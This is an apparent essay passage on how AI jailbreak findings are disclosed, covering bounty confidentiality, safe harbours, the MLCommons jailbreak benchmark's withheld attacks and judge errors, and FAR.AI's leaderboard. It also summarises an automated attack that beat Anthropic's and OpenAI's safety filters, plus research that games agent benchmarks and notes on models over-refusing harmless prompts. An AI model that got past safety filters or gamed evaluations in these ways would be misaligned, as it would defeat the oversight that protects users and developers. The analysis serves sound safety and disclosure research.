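SDMI offered up to $10,000 for a successful attack, but winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect the money. A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten gave up the money to keep the right to publish. The checker accepted the team's attacks on all four watermarks. The team described them in *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) and planned to present the paper at a workshop in April 2001.

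Before the workshop, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf. He warned that publication could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing copy protection. The team withdrew the paper. The association then said it had never intended to sue, but in June Felten's team asked a federal court to declare that publishing was lawful.

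The team presented the paper at a USENIX security conference that August and was not sued. The judge dismissed the team's case in November, and early in 2002 the team decided not to appeal, citing assurances from the industry and the US government. No court ruled on whether the threat had a legal basis. SDMI had suspended its work in May 2001 without agreeing on a technology.

SDMI let contestants choose between money and publication, but OpenAI's biology testers must sign a confidentiality agreement before they start. The SDMI episode is a poor argument against all confidentiality, because the music industry was protecting its revenue, while a biology jailbreak might contribute to deaths. It better supports putting permission to publish in writing before testing starts, since Felten's team thought it had that permission and still spent months in a legal dispute.

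### Testing without an invitation

Many people test AI models without an invitation. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt AI safety research from the part of the law that SDMI had invoked. It recommended against an exemption because it concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Its terms of service may also restrict the research, as Young found when comparing filters.

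In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers offer safety researchers a safe harbour from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses access cannot finish the work. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal against suspensions.

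An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and in a company's logs, someone testing a filter with questions about nerve agents looks much like someone who wants a nerve agent. Vetting by an independent body would help, but it would exclude some capable people without institutional backing. A developer could reasonably offer broad protection for research on bias or privacy and require vetting for research on weapons.

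OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing of its models but did not make an equally explicit legal promise. Other large developers mostly protected people looking for ordinary security flaws, so those who studied a model's answers could not be sure they were protected.

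In the older version of its security rules, OpenAI promises a legal safe harbour for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, if researchers follow its policy. They must keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. On a plain reading, someone who finds a jailbreak uninvited gets legal protection but no reward, and has to wait for permission to publish. These terms are still more generous than those of the biology bounties, which mention no end date for confidentiality.

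A safe harbour does not ensure that a flaw report reaches every affected company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, called for a standard reporting form, for developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and for a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected. If one jailbreak worked on five companies' models, the finder would file one report instead of five.

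OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty partly provides the wider reporting they wanted, but it excludes jailbreaks, the flaws most likely to affect several companies. No large developer seems to have committed to a shared centre. The agreement among Frontier Model Forum members has a similar purpose, but it gives outside researchers no way to confirm that a warning has arrived.

### Evaluators inside the companies

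In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Evaluators inside a company could see the reports that its bounty testers may not discuss, and check whether staff had fixed the flaws. However, the pledges concern access and do not by themselves give the evaluators a right to publish what they find.

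## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and the choice of what to withhold

A company that runs its own bounty decides what the public learns about the attacks that worked, and the organiser of an independent benchmark has to make the same decision. Readers will trust a comparison of several developers' models more if they can see the attacks, but anyone who can see the attacks can also use them. When MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities that develops tests for AI, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026, it published the scores and kept the attacks secret.

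### The same prompts with and without an attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models. They ranked candidates by recent downloads and took at most one from each developer in each of two size classes. Three are what MLCommons calls "accessible" models, with up to 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five are larger. A fixed selection rule was a sensible precaution because Google makes two of the models and some of the paper's co-authors are from Google DeepMind.

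The 264 starting prompts cover eleven hazards, such as violent crime, defamation and weapons of mass destruction, with 24 prompts for each. The models answered the prompts as written, then versions altered by twelve known jailbreaks. Each prompt was a single message in a new conversation. MLCommons takes the jailbreaks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing its own. The results cover only eleven of the twelve jailbreaks because the judging software could not reliably assess the other one.

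The software gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone cause it. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns poisoning and then gives usable instructions would score 0 on the first scale and 2 on the second, so it would count as unsafe.

MLCommons's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe answers when the attacks begin:

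Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack.

Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table gives the results for some of the hazards. The counts in its second column follow from the percentages, since eight models answering 24 prompts each give 192 answers.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain prompts | Unsafe answers under attack | Resilience Gap |
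| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% (3 of 192) | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% (7 of 192) | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% (10 of 192) | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Privacy | 17.71% (34 of 192) | 20.60% | 2.89 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% (39 of 192) | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% (234 of 2,112) | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

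Without an attack, the models refused prompts about violent crime and weapons most often, so attacks had the most room to increase unsafe answers there. A small gap does not mean a model is safe, because a model that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero.

### Models that did better under attack

Unsafe answers rose by an average of 7.57 points under attack, but that figure describes neither the smaller nor the larger models well. The three smaller models had an average rise of about 21 points, or about 63 in total. If all eight models count equally, their combined rise is only 60.6 points, so the five larger models must average slightly below zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly.

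Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative gaps and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. A model may have failed to understand an altered prompt and so given a useless but harmless answer. The judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer and passed it as safe. Or the model may have refused because it recognised the signs of a jailbreak.

A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak will probably also wrongly refuse more harmless prompts, but the benchmark can't measure this because it contains no harmless prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of attack prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each attack with a harmless counterpart and reports a score for wrongful refusals.

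The choice of starting prompts may also have shrunk the gaps. The researchers kept a prompt only if the judge had flagged answers from at least two of twelve models, then favoured prompts that most models had answered safely. If the judge tends to wrongly flag safe answers to certain prompts, this procedure would select more of those prompts and inflate the count of unsafe answers before any attack.

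### The judge's errors

The researchers checked the judge against 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which makes false alarms more common.

These rates cannot apply to the benchmark itself. If *t* is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with these error rates would flag

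0.836 × *t* + 0.379 × (1 − *t*)

of all answers. Even if every answer were safe, it would flag 37.9%. But the judge flagged only 11.08% of the answers to plain prompts and 18.65% of those under attack. Perhaps the labelled answers were unusually hard to judge, or the paper defines one of the error rates incorrectly. In either case, the judge's error rate on the answers behind the published scores is unknown.

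This matters because the overall gap is small. Even if the models were no less safe under attack, the judge could produce the same result by wrongly flagging an extra 7.57% of answers because the attacks made them look strange. This kind of error alone is less likely to explain the smaller models' gap of 21 points.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models. They grade each model by comparing its rate with that of a fixed reference model, so errors that affect all models equally partly cancel out. They acknowledge that the errors may differ between models, which would make the grades wrong too.

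The human labels are uncertain as well. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. They agreed less on the two underlying scales, where the scores were 0.54 and 0.63. Each of the other 819 answers had one labeller.

### What MLCommons published

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Names, overall grades and overall gaps | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
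| Hazards | Results for all eight models combined | The prompts and answers behind them |
| Attacks | A classification of attacks, and combined results for each category | Which attacks it used, the altered prompts, the code, and which attack went with which starting prompt |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining verdicts |
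| Human labels | How many, and how well people agreed | The individual labels |

MLCommons says that authorised auditors and trusted researchers may inspect the withheld evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attack code. That is better than no review, but readers have more reason to trust a reviewer from outside the consortium, especially one who is free to publish criticism.

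MLCommons cannot recall a published result, so it treated every release as permanent and decided what to withhold based on the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered factors such as how severe and reversible the damage could be and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. It therefore expects never to publish weapons results for individual models.

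MLCommons also withholds some results because they may be inaccurate. An unreliable result for one model could mislead its users or unfairly damage its developer. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons plans to publish those results later, but only with margins of error. It cannot yet calculate these properly because it does not know enough about the judge's mistakes.

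In its June 2026 article *The patch model is breaking*, MLCommons argued that AI evaluators need a new way to disclose what they find. Maple and colleagues cite the article when they warn that findings meant for developers can also point attackers to vulnerable systems and effective kinds of attack. They explain that the usual practice of telling the vendor and waiting for a patch fits benchmarks badly, because a benchmark compares many systems instead of reporting one defect, and nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial.

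### Which doubts an outsider could settle

Outsiders can investigate some of the doubts about the study without the withheld material. Anyone can download more open-weight models and test whether smaller ones hold up worse against publicly known attacks. They could also test a different cutoff between large and accessible models. The study counts Gemma 4 31B as large, presumably because its exact size is slightly over the limit. Because its gap is negative, counting it as accessible would have lowered that group's average gap from about 21 points to below 16.

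MLCommons drew its starting prompts from a public collection of about 12,000, so an outsider could also rerun the plain-prompt test with a larger sample. That would give more precise estimates than figures such as the three unsafe answers out of 192 on violent crime.

Outside researchers can partly investigate the negative gaps. They could apply known jailbreaks to harmless requests and count the refusals to see whether a model reacts to the disguise itself. They could also check whether the model can read the altered text by asking for an explanation of it. These tests could identify a likely cause but not confirm that it explains MLCommons's results, since the secret attacks may behave differently.

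Nobody can determine how often the judge errs without the labelled answers. An outsider could build another judge from the published scoring rules, but its error rate would not show the original's. MLCommons could release the labelled answers for less dangerous hazards, such as defamation, with any personal details removed. Readers could then check whether the labels are sensible and investigate why the stated error rates do not fit the scores.

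A more specific doubt concerns Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three smaller models tested. MLCommons had meant to exclude any model that helped build the attacks, but later discovered that one of the eleven attacks had used Qwen to write its prompts. If *R* is Qwen's rate of unsafe answers under attack, dropping that attack could lower the rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10, or six percentage points if *R* is 40%. Maple and colleagues say this would not change Qwen's grade. But they had also used Qwen as one of three models for choosing the most effective attack settings, which could have raised its rate on all eleven attacks. Readers can leave Qwen out and average the other two small models, but they would need the secret results to correct Qwen's score.

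### Researchers who published more

JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, takes nearly the opposite approach. Maple and colleagues note that its organisers require people who submit attacks to make them public, so that others can reproduce the results. The organisers also argued that their examples added little to what attackers could already find.

The 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, raised the question earlier. They had developed an attack on open models that also worked on closed ones. They told the affected companies before publishing the paper and releasing the code. They reasoned that publishing would warn people about an attack that any determined team would eventually have found.

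Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed less about a more powerful attack. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their automated attack beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that checks messages to GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The researchers tested the filters guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and these may not have been the version that Anthropic described as unbroken in January 2026.

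The attack worked without access to the filters' weights or scores, using only whether each message was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. These figures leave out the months of research needed to develop the attack. The tests on GPT-5 also used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many blocked messages. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies watch for patterns across many messages as well as judging each conversation separately.

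The paper describes the core method but omits some refinements and human-written jailbreaks "to reduce proliferation risk". Readers can still understand how the attack works and judge the main claim, and developers can prepare for similar attacks, but anyone who wants to use the attack has to do more of the work themselves. This is a reasonable compromise when the main lesson for defenders, to monitor patterns of queries, does not depend on the missing details.

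The institute's choice has the same purpose as guidance from ISED Canada, a government department. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to document their methods openly but withhold details that could enable misuse or make the test less valid.

### Publishing in stages

Researchers can also publish different details at different times. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for time-limited embargoes in place of the lasting confidentiality that AI bounties usually require. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their findings in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also warn governments and other affected developers during the embargo.

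In the longer term, they want an independent reporting centre, much like the one Longpre and colleagues called for. The centre would also grade each flaw and publish how long companies take to repair it. Since 1988, computer security has had a body that coordinates repairs between vendors. MLCommons's disclosure plan covers evidence from its own benchmark, while the centre would also handle reports from outsiders.

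Anthropic already runs something similar for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and they can tell other developers and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic offers better terms for these jailbreaks than for those involving biological and chemical weapons because the US government's intervention over Fable 5 put pressure on it, not because the risks differ. Another possible reason is that a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after the developer fixes the filter.

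An embargo works only if the developer responds. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A fixed deadline would let a researcher warn the public even if the developer never responds. Under the proposal, the full prompt would stay confidential even after the embargo ends, because the jailbreak might still work.

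### Direct reuse by attackers

The most obvious risk of publishing an attack is that someone copies it and uses it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) provides evidence that copied attacks can work. The research group FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, used software to combine them, and tried 1,500 combinations on each of four commercial models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

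| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Human experts guided 500 of the combinations for each model. The other 1,000 were random, and even these included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. An attacker therefore needs little skill to turn public techniques into a jailbreak that works on a poorly defended model.

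The same results are evidence that publication can help defenders. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found is of a known type, with defences that other developers already use in their products. Although the attack techniques were public, they did not easily break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test cannot show how much the developers of these two models learned from published attacks rather than private testing. It also used only combinations of known techniques, so it does not show that either model would withstand a new attack like the AI Security Institute's.

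There is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. These reports show that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not connect either case to an attack that researchers published. Maple and colleagues give no example of harm from released test material.

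Secrecy protects the eight models that MLCommons tested less than it might seem to, because someone who can remove a model's safeguards has little need for a jailbreak. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI could tamper with the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

Even so, the benchmark's attacks may be more useful than the papers they came from. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the original papers' success rates, partly because newer models resist old attacks better and partly because researchers define success differently. The team then chose the settings that worked best on their development models. Publishing the finished prompts would save an attacker that work, so JailbreakBench's argument that such examples add little applies less well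 to this collection.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a way to assess this added value. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scale rates a jailbreak for cyberattacks from 0 to 3 on each of four measures: what the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale rates danger and doesn't set rules for publication, but researchers could use it to justify withholding one attack and releasing another.

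### Attacks that carry over to closed models

Publishing attacks on open models is riskier if those attacks also work on the closed models that most people use. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen. How often attacks transfer depends heavily on the target model. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. FAR.AI's random attacks beat two commercial models and failed on two others.

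MLCommons did not test any closed models, so it has no results on whether its own attacks would work on them. Releasing prompts that worked only on weak open models would probably endanger well-defended products less than releasing prompts that also worked on a strong model. MLCommons could test the prompts on closed models before deciding what to release, although the developers of those models would then see them.

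Published results can help attackers even when the prompts are withheld. An attacker refused by one model can use a list of the weakest models for each hazard to choose another. FAR.AI accepted this risk and named the models it broke, which also lets customers avoid those models and puts pressure on their developers. MLCommons gives each model an overall score but does not say which is worst on weapons. FAR.AI's choice is easier to defend if its ranking leads developers to fix their models, but its launch announcement came too early to show whether it does.

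### Dangerous subject matter in the test data

In a benchmark on weapons, as in OpenAI's biology bounties, both the questions and the answers can be sensitive. The answers are usually more dangerous, and readers can still check whether the questions are reasonable when the answers are withheld.

Scale AI has published 500 of the roughly 1,010 attack prompts in Fortress, a collection that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. MLCommons's starting prompts also come from a public collection, so MLCommons is mainly withholding the altered versions and the answers. Maple and colleagues justify this by pointing to the harm that publication could cause, but they don't cite a case in which published test questions contributed to an attack. The precaution can still be reasonable, particularly for weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

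There is firmer evidence that publishing test questions helps, at least on less dangerous subjects. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to show that most of the questions in a supposedly forbidden political set were borderline because the original researchers had published them. Readers of the MLCommons paper cannot check its altered prompts for similar mistakes.

### Tests spoiled by training

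Publishing a test also risks contamination, because developers may train on it. BIML (2026), a machine learning security institute, says this often happens to AI benchmarks. HiveTraceLab's check of its own filter suggests the effect can be small, which is a reason to measure contamination rather than assume it makes a score worthless.

Contamination could even make a model look worse on the Resilience Gap. A model trained to refuse MLCommons's public starting prompts would give fewer unsafe answers when asked plainly, so its gap would widen unless it also improved under attack. MLCommons plans to draw future starting prompts from a private collection, which would reduce this problem.

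Keeping the judge secret involves a similar trade-off. A developer who knew exactly how the judge worked could train a model to satisfy it without making the model's answers safer. BIML cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, that found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a task. But outsiders who can examine a scoring program can also find and report such faults. A secret judge may have the same faults, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

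A benchmark can keep only part of its material private. Scale AI's public prompts let outsiders check the quality of the questions, while its private ones help show whether a model does better only on examples it may have seen. MLCommons could similarly release old attacks when it replaces them. Developers would learn which attacks had beaten their models, and the current test would stay secret.

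Secrecy also limits which models MLCommons can test. It left closed models out of this release partly because it could not control what their developers would do with the prompts, and partly because the developers' terms of service might forbid such testing. The scores therefore omit most of the leading commercial chatbots. MLCommons plans to include closed models later, but it will then have to show the secret prompts to the developers most able to train on them.
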